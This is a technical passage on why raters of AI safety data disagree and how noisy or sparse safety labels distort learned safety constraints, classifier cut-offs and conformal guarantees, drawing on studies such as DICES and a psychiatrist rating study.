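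Whether a dose is lethal or a car hit a cyclist does not depend on how raters vote, so Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. If the three raters rejected the swerve because they had noticed a cyclist whom the other seven overlooked, the three are right, and the clarity score of 0.92 does not show that the majority missed a hazard. Still, treating disagreement as error remains more common, and Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) criticise this habit in a review of research from seven conferences.

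### What agreement statistics measure

Before asking why raters disagree, one needs to know how much they disagree, and the percentage of matching labels is a poor guide when unsafe cases are rare. Suppose two raters label the same 1,000 conversations:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Rater A: safe | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

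They agree on 940 conversations, or 94%. But two raters who each picked 40 conversations at random would also agree on most of them, because nearly everything would get the label "safe" from both. The expected agreement by chance, C, is 0.04² + 0.96², or 92.3%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement A exceeds chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-C}{1-C}=\frac{0.940-0.923}{1-0.923}\approx 0.22$$

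If each rater had called half the conversations unsafe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. The actual kappa of 0.22 still reflects a real problem, because both raters flagged only ten of the 70 conversations that either flagged. A constraint learned from rater A's labels would therefore forbid largely different things from one learned from rater B's.

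Yet Passonneau and Carpenter point out that kappa can also be low for accurate raters when one class dominates. For example, two raters who each label 90% of items correctly, with independent errors, agree 82% of the time whatever share of the items is unsafe. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the items are unsafe, but only 0.25 if 5% are.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for chance agreement, and works with any number of raters and with scores as well as categories. It estimates chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled together. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between the items rather than differences between raters or random error. Like kappa, it tends to be low when the items are much alike, because there are then few differences for the raters to agree on.

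### A hundred raters for one conversation

Most safety datasets have three to five labels per item, too few to show whether a split among raters is typical. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has many more. People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies in conversations of up to five turns, and raters then judged the chatbot's last reply. One pool of 173 raters in India and the United States covered 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. Another 123 raters in the United States, recruited to balance age and ethnic groups, each rated the same 350 conversations.

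The 1,340 conversations received over 2.5 million ratings, a total that includes answers to detailed sub-questions, such as whether a reply contained misinformation. Counting each rater's review of a conversation once gives about 115,000. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters in the American pool for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 called the conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33%, and were unsure in the rest.

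The rule for combining the sub-questions may itself create disagreement. A rater's verdict counted as unsafe if she answered "yes" to any of 16 questions. If she wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, and her errors were independent, she would mark about 28% of safe conversations unsafe. An unsafe verdict may therefore come from a strict rater or from a mistaken answer.

Agreement within demographic groups varied, but the pattern depended on the statistic. By a chance-corrected measure, Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups. By the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed more and multiracial raters less. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some characteristics matter more than others for how people perceive safety. However, these comparisons measure agreement within each group, so they don't show whether the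 groups reached different verdicts. The groups were also small, with 13 multiracial and 25 white raters after the exclusions.

There was a larger difference between the crowd and the company's own trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the majority called safe, and 4% safe that the majority called unsafe. Careless mistakes probably don't explain this, because independent mistakes mostly cancel out among a hundred votes, and five other experts had checked each expert label. Most of the raters must have differed from the experts in some shared way. They may have applied a more lenient standard, understood the questions differently or been unaware of a subtle harm, but the vote counts can't show which.

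### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts working from common instructions largely agree, as they should if disagreement came mainly from a lack of expertise. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or addiction. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a written description of every score, without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

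| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

By a common rule of thumb, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, and every factor was below that threshold. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the correlation, but only to 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening.

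The alpha of −0.203 means that two psychiatrists' scores for the same reply differed more, on average, than two scores drawn at random from the whole pool. This happened mainly because the raters used different parts of the scale. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. The intraclass correlation for the same factor is slightly positive, so the raters did not rank the replies in opposite orders.

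Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for up to an hour. Rater A looked first for anything that might hurt the user and was satisfied if a reply avoided it. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and failed a safe but cold reply if it made the user close the chat. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Rater C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the model said outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A thought it enough for the reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which more practice together would not reconcile.

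The wording of the scale may explain at least part of the gap on boundaries more simply. A reply scored 2 if it had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Rater C may have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and rater A on the recommendation. Rewording the scale might have brought their scores closer, but nobody tried it.

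On the published scale for the two harm factors, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so rater C, whose scores averaged above 4.7, apparently saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues read these high scores as a sign that C saw the most. This apparent misreading undercuts their account of C as consistently the most demanding of the three. The psychiatrists also seem to have considered most replies fairly harmless, since the other two raters' averages were at most about 0.7 points lower. The low correlations for harm may therefore partly reflect how few replies were dangerous, just as kappa can be low when unsafe cases are rare.

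The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that might support suicidal thoughts or self-harm than about replies that might punish behaviour linked to ADHD. Their scores had a mean absolute deviation of 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602, although the disagreement on suicide and self-harm has drawn the most attention. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. Agreement was no better on the topics where a wrong label could lead to a death.

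The study had only three raters, one for each philosophy, so it cannot separate the effect of a safety-first outlook from rater A's personal habit of giving high scores. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every reply only once, so the study did not measure how often a psychiatrist would contradict herself. The interviews came after the ratings, so the raters may have given tidier reasons than the ones they had acted on. Low agreement is also familiar in psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of diagnostic criteria in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder. They call their result an existence proof that needs replication. The result gives little reason to expect the same among chemists judging whether a text explains how to make a nerve agent.

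Rater B mentioned that psychiatrists may disagree because they picture different patients. The message gives little information about who wrote it, and a reply that suits one patient may harm another. Three careful psychiatrists with identical standards could therefore give three different scores, and all could be right about the patient they had in mind.

### A model of each rater's policy

Interviewing raters about their reasons is slow, and their answers are often unreliable. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to infer a rater's reasons from her labels alone. They distinguish three sources of disagreement. The first is operational failure, where a rater misunderstands the task or carries it out badly, which calls for better training and checks. The second is an ambiguous policy, which its writers need to clarify.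 The third is a difference in raters' values, which someone has to decide how to take into account. They concede that the last two overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. For instance, a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a history lesson may quote a slur, and any answer will favour some people's view of offence over others'.

Their method begins with a vocabulary of concepts. GPT-4o listed the words and phrases relevant to safety in BeaverTails, and after merging near-duplicates the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An automatic procedure then marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. These marks are the same for every rater, so any difference between the fitted models must come from how raters respond to the content. One version of the model for rater k is

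$$\Pr(\text{rater } k\text{ labels } x\text{ unsafe})=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{c}w_{kc}\,z_c(x)\Big),\qquad w_{kc}\ge 0$$

z_c(x) is 1 if text x contains concept c and 0 otherwise, and σ turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model means choosing the baseline b_k and the weights w_kc that make the rater's actual labels most probable. No weight can be negative, so a concept can make a text look more dangerous but never safer. The other version is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts. It predicts "unsafe" if the text matches any rule. To compare two raters, one looks for concepts or rules that appear in only one of their models.

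As a check, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to label texts once as a rater who considers weapons harmless and once as a rater who considers drugs harmless. The fitted models recovered the difference, but for five ordinary language-model raters they predicted only 71% to 83% of the labels on new texts.

Those five raters, GPT-4o, its smaller version and three small Qwen models, also disagreed with each other. When they judged BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, every pair gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the samples. The human crowdworkers who built BeaverTails disagreed about 18% of the time across the whole dataset. Tiredness and boredom can't explain disagreement between language models, so a vague question and different training may be enough to produce disagreement on this scale. All five models are well behind current systems, and newer ones may agree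 more often.

Oesterling and colleagues then fitted models to the 123 American raters in DICES and compared these models with one fitted to the expert labels. They added concepts that describe how the user and the chatbot behave. Some raters marked conversations unsafe whenever the user was abusive, even if the chatbot replied safely, although the task was to judge the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without contradicting a harmful statement. A third group objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics. The experts considered such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as an operational failure and the other two as gaps in the policy.

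They also compared demographic groups by fitting a model to each group's majority vote. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and then asked about Mount Everest. Most millennial raters considered this unsafe, but older raters tended to accept it. College-educated raters objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, while raters with less education did not. For most groups, the models also identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

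This evidence is suggestive at best. Each rater's model is based on 350 labels, and with so many possible combinations of concepts, some rules will separate two groups by chance. The 123 raters apparently include the 19 whom Aroyo's team discarded, so some of the inferred policies may describe people who were clicking at random. All three patterns also concern raters who were stricter than the experts, but when the crowd's majority disagreed with the experts, it was usually more lenient. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about, but not why. A rater who condemns the whole conversation may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot should not stay in a conversation with an abusive user.

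### Telling a mistake from a different standard

Existing labels can help distinguish a rater's slips from her use of a different standard. Slips should be scattered across items, while a different standard affects the same kind of item every time. One can therefore fit a model to half of her labels and test whether it predicts her departures from the majority in the other half. If it does, the departures are not random, but they could still come from a consistent misunderstanding rather than different values. For example, a model could easily predict the departures of the DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot.

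Having each rater label the same items twice measures slips more directly. People contradict themselves even on plain questions of fact. In an example from the University of York's teaching text *Measurement in Health and Disease*, 94 schoolchildren were asked whether they had ever smoked, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. Eight gave different answers, though some may have lied to the interviewer. If two raters share a standard and slip independently at the same rate, each should contradict herself about as often as she disagrees with the other. So if they disagree on 20% of items and each contradicts herself on about 20%, slips can explain all the disagreement, but if each contradicts herself on only 5%, most of it comes from a stable difference between the raters. The gap between sessions needs to be long enough for the raters to forget their earlier answers.

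A stable difference between raters may still come from a misreading or a gap in knowledge, and clearer instructions or more information should then remove the difference. For example, a developer could remind the DICES raters to judge only the chatbot's reply and have them relabel the conversations. The psychiatrists could rate the same replies again with a description of the user, which would show how much of their disagreement came from picturing different patients.

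Aroyo and Welty warn that detailed guidelines can also produce agreement that means little, because raters choose answers they do not believe in. In their example, a guideline treated statements about location as permanent, so raters had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington based on a sentence about her leaving the city. One way to guard against this is to ask raters separately whether the policy forbids a reply and whether it should. A psychiatrist may then correctly label a reply as violating the policy because it lacks a required disclaimer, and still say that she thinks the requirement is a bad one.

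## What does the theory of noisy labels predict for a constraint?

Once a written policy settles what counts as unsafe, most cases have a right answer, and labels that differ from it are errors, which occur at rates a and m. Theorists have studied how such errors affect a learner since the 1980s. Most of their results concern ordinary classifiers, and most are reassuring. But a constraint compares a risk, a total or an error rate with a fixed limit, and the same mathematics is less reassuring about that comparison.

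### Why ordinary classification survives

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied the simplest kind of label noise. Every label flips with the same probability, so a and m are equal. Their learner has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is right, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with the first treatment of label noise in this branch of learning theory.

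Suppose a rule is wrong on a share w of cases. It disagrees with the label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

$$w(1-a)+(1-w)\,a=a+(1-2a)\,w$$

The right rule has w = 0 and disagrees at rate a. Any other rule disagrees more often, as long as a is below one half. Noise narrows the gaps between the rules but leaves their order alone. To be wrong on at most a share ε of cases, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

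$$n\ge\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2a)^2}$$

examples. With 1,000 candidate rules, a tolerance of 5% and 99% confidence, this comes to about 9,800 examples if the labels are perfect, 27,100 if a fifth of them are wrong and 244,000 if two fifths are. (These are upper bounds, and Angluin and Laird mention a tighter one.) The learner need not know a beforehand, because the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of it. The catch is computation. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable even when the rules are very simple.

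Real labels rarely have equal noise rates. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) that learning also works under class-conditional noise with unequal rates, provided a and m sum to less than one. They adjust the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction in training, so that its average over noisy labels equals its average over the true ones. Their bound on the remaining error has a term that grows as 1/(1 − a − m), so the number of labels needed grows roughly as the square of 1/(1 − a − m). At the noise rates estimated for BeaverTails, 15.4% and 11.1%, a learner would need a little under twice as many labels as with clean data. On an artificial dataset, their methods classified over 88% of cases correctly even with 40% of the training labels corrupted.

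### The risk that labels record

The results above concern how often a classifier is right. For a constraint, one needs to know what noise does to the estimated risk of a state. A learned constraint sees only some features of a situation, such as speed and visibility, and the same features may go with a safe outcome one day and an unsafe one the next. Let r be the true risk of a state, meaning the share of such cases that are unsafe. Raters give an unsafe label to a share 1 − m of the unsafe cases and to a share a of the safe ones, so the recorded risk is

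$$\tilde r=(1-m)\,r+a\,(1-r)=a+(1-a-m)\,r$$

This is a straight line that starts at a instead of zero and rises less steeply than the true risk. When a and m are equal, the formula rearranges to

$$\tilde r-\tfrac12=(1-2a)\left(r-\tfrac12\right)$$

so the recorded risk is above one half exactly when the true risk is. With 20% noise in both directions, for example, a true risk of 40% becomes 44% and a true risk of 60% becomes 56%. A classifier that asks only which label is more likely gives the same answers as before.

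The cut-off moves if safe and unsafe states are mislabeled at different rates. When a fraction a of safe states is labeled unsafe and a fraction m of unsafe states is labeled safe, a recorded risk of one half corresponds to a true risk of (½ − a)/(1 − a − m). Measured against Gemini's judgments, the keyword-based text labels behind the Protect guard had an a of roughly 36% and an m of 1.6%. If those errors had depended only on whether a text was truly unsafe, a classifier trained on the labels would have flagged texts at a true risk of 22% or more, instead of 50%.

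The riskier of two states still has the higher recorded risk, though, so a rule that blocks the riskiest 5% of proposed actions would pick the same actions from noisy labels as from clean ones, given enough labels. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) identifies another rule that noise does not change. Blocking every state that is riskier than average maximises the average of two shares, the share of unsafe cases blocked and the share of safe cases allowed. Noise changes the average risk by the same linear formula as it changes each state's risk, so the same states remain above average.

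### A strict limit

A safety constraint usually sets a numerical limit on risk instead. If it forbids any state with a risk above 1%, and a and m are both 5%, then even a state with no risk has a recorded risk of 5%. Every state therefore looks forbidden, and a system that treated recorded risk as true risk would never act.

The recorded risk equals the true risk at r = a/(a + m). Below that point the labels overstate the risk, and above it they understate it. If a and m are equal, the crossing point is one half. For a limit of 1%, class-conditional noise makes the constraint too strict unless m is more than 99 times a. In Civil Comments, where the confirmed errors were mostly missed hazards, m was about 11% and a about 0.4%. This puts the crossing point at 3.5%, so a 1% limit would still be too strict.

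Missed hazards have little effect on a strict limit if they are evenly spread. If m is 20% and a is zero, the recorded risk is 0.8r, so a limit of 1% on recorded risk allows states with a true risk of up to 1.25%. A state that is always unsafe exceeds the limit unless raters miss at least 99% of its hazards. An ordinary classifier with a threshold of one half would allow that state once raters missed more than 50% of its hazards.

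Adjusting the limit can correct for false alarms in the labels, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate, a, can undo the correction. Natarajan and colleagues prove that, for any cut-off d, a limit of d on the true risk is equivalent to a limit of a + (1 − a − m)d on the recorded risk. In the example, a limit of 1% becomes 5.9%, only 0.9 percentage points above the recorded risk of a harmless state. If a is really 4%, a state with a recorded risk of 5.9% has a true risk of 2.1%, about twice the intended limit. If a is really 6%, harmless states are over the limit again.

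Telling 5.0% from 5.9% also takes many labels. If labels are clean, 299 consecutive safe labels rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence. With the noise, this takes around 1,850 labels for the same kind of state, and the test would still clear a harmless state only about half the time. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the designer knows a and m exactly.

### A budget for a whole run

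The same line applies to totals. If a run has T steps, of which V are unsafe, its expected recorded cost is

$$aT+(1-a-m)\,V$$

Because of the first term, a safe run of 1,000 steps has 30 counted violations on average when a is 3%, which exceeds a budget of 25. Because of the second, a run with 31 real violations stays within that budget on average when m is 20% and a is zero.

The number of false alarms in a safe run's labels varies by about five around its average of 30, so roughly one safe run in five would come in at 25 or below by chance. But the budget of 25 applies to the average over runs, and averaging removes the scatter without removing the bias. After thousands of safe runs, the recorded average settles at 30, so more data only strengthens the wrong conclusion that the policy exceeds the budget. If runs have a fixed length, no policy can bring the average down to 25, and an algorithm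 with a Lagrange multiplier will keep raising the weight on the constraint until reward hardly matters.

A designer who knows the noise rates can correct for them by raising the budget, in this example from 25 to about 54. The correction for a grows with the length of the run, so it is largest when runs are long and violations are rare. An error of one percentage point in the estimate of a shifts the corrected budget by about ten violations per 1,000 steps.

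### A cap on missed hazards

Designers can also limit a learned constraint's errors directly by capping the share of hazards it may miss and, within that cap, keeping false alarms as low as possible. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) examines how label errors affect this cap.

In their main illustration, a model scores cases that are either unsafe or safe, and higher scores look safer. The scores of unsafe cases follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and those of safe cases one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The constraint allows a case if its score is above a cut-off, and it may allow at most 5% of the unsafe cases. With correct labels, the cut-off is 1.645, because 5% of the unsafe scores lie above it. About 36% of the safe scores lie below the cut-off, and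 these are the constraint's false alarms.

If 15% of the cases labelled unsafe are really safe, the procedure still relies on the labels and sets the cut-off at the score that 5% of the unsafe-labelled cases exceed. At a cut-off of 1.645, about 64% of the mislabelled safe cases pass, as they should, but the procedure counts each of them as a missed hazard. This makes the recorded miss rate 13.8%, so the procedure raises the cut-off to 2.52, where the recorded rate is 5%. At that cut-off, the constraint really misses only 0.6% of hazards, and nine tenths of the recorded misses are safe cases, but the false-alarm rate is 70%.

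The 15% in this example is the share of unsafe labels that are wrong, which can be very different from a, the share of safe cases labelled unsafe. If 5% of cases are unsafe and raters catch them all, an a of 0.9% makes 15% of the unsafe labels wrong. Class-conditional missed hazards do no harm here, because they remove unsafe cases from the calibration set at random and the remaining ones still have the right distribution of scores.

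In practice labels are limited, so the procedure adds a margin for an unlucky sample. It sorts the scores of the unsafe-labelled cases and picks a cut-off high enough that the miss rate exceeds the cap with a probability of at most δ. When the cap and δ are both 5%, this takes at least 59 unsafe-labelled cases. Lowering the cap to 1% raises the minimum to 299, so sparse labels can make a guarantee impossible. Yao and colleagues repeated the example 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes, from 200 to 2,000 unsafe labels. The true miss rates were always far below 5%, so ignoring this kind of noise kept the constraint safe but made it much less useful.

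### Why the correction needs a cautious estimate

Yao and colleagues then tried to win back the lost usefulness. The recorded miss rate is too high because safe cases pass more often than unsafe ones, and one can estimate the excess from noisy labels if the noise is known. Let u be the share of unsafe-labelled cases that are really unsafe, and v the share of safe-labelled cases that are really unsafe. For any cut-off,

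$$\text{recorded miss rate}-\text{true miss rate}=\frac{1-u}{u-v}\,\big(\tilde S-\tilde U\big)$$

where S̃ and Ũ are the shares of safe-labelled and unsafe-labelled cases that pass. If v is 15% in the example above, then at 2.52 the two shares differ by 20.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 0.15/0.70 gives an excess of 4.4 points, which is the difference between the recorded 5% and the true 0.6%. The corrected procedure subtracts the excess and can then lower the cut-off.

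If the designer overstates the noise, the procedure subtracts too much and the constraint misses more hazards than the cap allows. Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which 5% of the labels in each recorded class were wrong. The cap was 10%, and the procedure was supposed to break it in no more than 10% of repetitions. It did so in the following shares of repetitions:

| Labels per class | Assumed 7% noise | Assumed 5% (correct) | Assumed 3% | Ignored noise |
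|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.6% | 7.8% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21.8% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 32.4% | 10.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 46.2% | 8.7% | 0.5% | 0% |

Overstating the noise by two points became more dangerous as the labels accumulated. The margin for chance error is wide enough to cover the mistake when there are few labels, but it shrinks as labels are added, while the mistake remains. Understating the noise was safe throughout and still better than ignoring it. With 2,000 labels per class, understating it gave a false-alarm rate of 23.0%, compared with 26.8% when the procedure ignored the noise and 20.1% when it used the exact noise rate.

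An estimate of the noise that is right on average isn't good enough, because it overstates the noise about half the time. Yao and colleagues confirmed this with simulated estimates centred on the true values. They also tested two established methods for training on noisy labels, which aim at overall accuracy and don't take the cap as an input. With 2,000 labels per class, one method exceeded the cap in about 13% of repetitions and the other in 62%.

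The corrected procedure also worked on real emails with artificial label errors. Yao and colleagues flipped 3.2% of the labels on genuine mail and 7.8% of those on spam, and capped the share of genuine mail blocked at 10%. Without the correction, the procedure almost never broke the cap, but it let through 15% to 31% of the spam, depending on the underlying classifier. When corrected using the true noise rates, it let through 12% to 23% and broke the cap in 8% to 10% of repetitions, as intended. They flipped the labels at random within each class, so the test doesn't show what happens when errors cluster.

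Yao and colleagues rely on experts in the field for a lower bound on the noise. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, object that such knowledge is rarely available, and that using a loose bound may work no better than ignoring the noise. They also show that one cannot in general recover the noise rates from noisy labels alone. For example, if some swerves labelled unsafe look mild, raters may have mislabelled safe swerves, or some unsafe swerves may really look mild. Both explanations can fit the recorded data perfectly while implying different noise rates.

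To get around this, Zhang and colleagues assume a particular mathematical relation between a case's features and its true class. In the two-class version, the logarithm of the odds that a case is unsafe is a weighted sum of its features. Under that assumption, noisy labels determine the noise rates, so nobody has to supply them. In their experiments, the method performed nearly as well as one given the truth. But if the assumed relation is wrong, the estimated rates can be wrong too.

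Existing audits of safety labels provide some evidence for a lower bound on the error rate. An audit that counts only confirmed errors suits this purpose better than an algorithm's estimate of all errors. Zhu's team estimated error rates in BeaverTails from neighbouring labels, and those estimates may be too high, which is the dangerous direction for this correction.

### Errors that cluster

All of these results assume class-conditional noise. Suppose instead that the raters' errors depend on how a case looks, with the cap still at 5%. They label every unsafe case with a score above 1 as safe, perhaps because such cases look harmless, and make no other mistakes. This affects 16% of the unsafe cases. The procedure now calibrates on the cases labelled unsafe, which all score 1 or lower, and sets the cut-off near 0.84, which 5% of them exceed. But 20% of all unsafe cases score above 0.84, so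 the constraint misses four times as many unsafe cases as the cap allows, while its recorded miss rate is exactly 5%.

If the same number of errors had fallen randomly on unsafe cases, the cut-off would have stayed at 1.645 and the cap would have held. The table shows the outcome for several kinds of error in the same example, assuming unlimited data.

| Fault in the labels | Cut-off | Hazards the constraint misses | Its false alarms |
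|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.645 | 5.0% | 36% |
| 16% of unsafe cases labelled safe, at random | 1.645 | 5.0% | 36% |
| Every unsafe case above 1 labelled safe | 0.84 | 20% | 12% |
| 15% of unsafe labels are on safe cases, at random | 2.52 | 0.6% | 70% |
| 15% of unsafe labels are on safe cases that score below 1 | 1.57 | 5.9% | 33% |
| Every unsafe case above 1 labelled safe, and 15% of unsafe labels on random safe cases | 2.43 | 0.8% | 67% |

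Whether label errors tighten or loosen a constraint depends on which cases raters get wrong. Even labeling safe cases as unsafe can loosen it. When raters make this mistake only on safe cases that look dangerous, they add low scores to the calibration set, and the cut-off falls slightly.

In the last row, random false alarms in the labels offset the effect of the clustered missed hazards. Correcting for the false alarms alone would return the cut-off to about 0.84 and the miss rate to 20%. Correcting only part of the noise can therefore be worse than correcting none.

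Label errors are dangerous when the features that mislead the rater also raise the model's score. Such errors are plausible, because adversarial prompts are written to look innocent, and a cyclist at dusk is hard for both a rater and a model to see. Errors that raters make because they are tired may be nearly random with respect to the score. But if raters miss hazards because of a disguise that also works on the model, the errors are concentrated around the scores where the cut-off has to be set.

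Clustered errors can mislead an ordinary classifier too. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of case, which can be applied to hazards. Suppose both kinds are unsafe, one makes up 90% of cases and the other 10%, and raters label 48% of the common kind and 60% of the rare kind as safe. The correct rule, that both kinds are unsafe, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls only the rare kind safe disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that minimizes disagreements picks it, and more labels make that choice more likely. The learner goes wrong even though the average noise is below one half, because the noise on the rare kind is above one half.

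The worst case is an adversary who knows the right rule and replaces a share of the examples with the most damaging ones. To keep the learner's error below 5%, that share must stay under about 4.8%. For a target error of ε, the limit is ε/(1 + ε), compared with one half for random label flips. Few raters are this malicious, but an agent that searches for hazards mislabelled as safe can have a similar effect on a constraint, even when the labelling errors were unintentional.

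### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. It replaces a single answer with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It scores how poorly the model's predictions fit the labels of cases the model has not trained on, and finds the score that about 90% of these cases do not exceed. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than that. The guarantee requires no assumption about the model, only that new cases come from the same source as the scored ones. A guard classifier could use such sets by allowing a prompt when the set contains only "safe" and sending it to a person when the set contains both labels.

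Wrong labels usually fit the model's predictions worse than right ones, so they raise the scores and the prediction sets grow. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* on 10,000 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They set the threshold for a target of 90%, using one person's label for each photograph. About 5% of these labels differed from the majority's, and the resulting sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

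The extra coverage can come with much larger prediction sets. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, studied a version that adjusts its threshold after every new label. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they replaced 15% of the labels with random ones. The average set held 171 classes, and coverage was 8.4 percentage points off its 90% target. A correction that used the known noise rate cut the average to 13 classes and the gap to 0.2 points. For a two-label guard, the equivalent would be a large number of prompts sent to people for review.

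Xi and colleagues also show that random noise can push coverage the other way. The size of the long-run gap depends on

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\left((1-\alpha)-\frac{\text{average set size}}{K}\right)$$

where ε is the share of labels replaced, 1 − α the target coverage and K the number of classes. When the sets are so large that the bracket turns negative, coverage falls below the target. This happens only if the model is very poor. With two labels and a 90% target, the average set would have to hold more than 1.8 of them.

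High overall coverage, however, is weak evidence that a guard catches rare hazards. If 2% of prompts are unsafe, a guard that always answers "safe" covers the true label 98% of the time but misses every hazard. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, therefore study coverage within each class. They set a separate threshold for each class, using the cases with that label. They show that noise changes coverage of the unsafe class, for example, by the difference between the share of truly unsafe cases that fall within the threshold and the share of unsafe-labelled cases that do. Noise can therefore raise or lower a class's coverage.

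For the unsafe class, this is the same calculation as the cap on missed hazards. In the running example with random false alarms in the labels, 99.4% of the true hazards fall within the threshold, compared with 95% of the recorded ones, so coverage is 4.4 points too high. When raters mark every unsafe case above 1 as safe, coverage is 15 points too low. Sesia and colleagues prove that class-conditional noise never lowers coverage as long as the model tends to give each label a better score when that label is true. They concede that it is unclear how to check this condition in practice.

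The condition can fail when the model has learned from the noisy labels. In a simulation with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues corrupted 5% of the labels in several ways, in both the training and the calibration data. Spreading the errors evenly raised coverage to about 94% for a model that knew the true probabilities of the noisy labels. Relabelling the rarest classes as the most common one lowered coverage. They compare this relabelling to medical data in which annotators mark a few abnormal cases as normal. Of the errors they tested, it is also the closest match to hazards labelled safe.

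Einbinder and colleagues also prove that no general guarantee is possible. For any label noise, some way of scoring cases makes a threshold set on noisy labels cover the true label less often than one set on clean labels would, and with enough noise the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. They regard such cases as pathological and unlikely without a malicious attacker. That may be fair for image labels, but guard classifiers routinely face malicious attackers.

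## What happens to a simulated agent when its safety labels are sparse or wrong?

The theory of noisy labels assumes that every case has its own label. But a simulated agent may take a thousand steps in one run, and labeling each one is too much work. Researchers therefore study supervisors who only report that something in a run, or in part of it, was unsafe. The learning method must then infer which steps were unsafe, and each safe step it marks as unsafe has in effect received a wrong label.

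### How a sparse label becomes a wrong one

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) have an evaluator watch a whole run and then judge it in fixed-length segments, marking a segment unsafe if any state in it was unsafe. Their method, reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), turns these labels into a cost for each state.

The direct approach would be to fit the probability that each state is safe, and multiply these probabilities to get the probability that the segment is safe. Over a long segment the product shrinks towards zero, which makes training unstable. RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every state in it and trains an ordinary classifier on the copies. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a state x approaches

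$$p_{\text{safe}}(x)=\frac{G(x)}{G(x)+B(x)}$$

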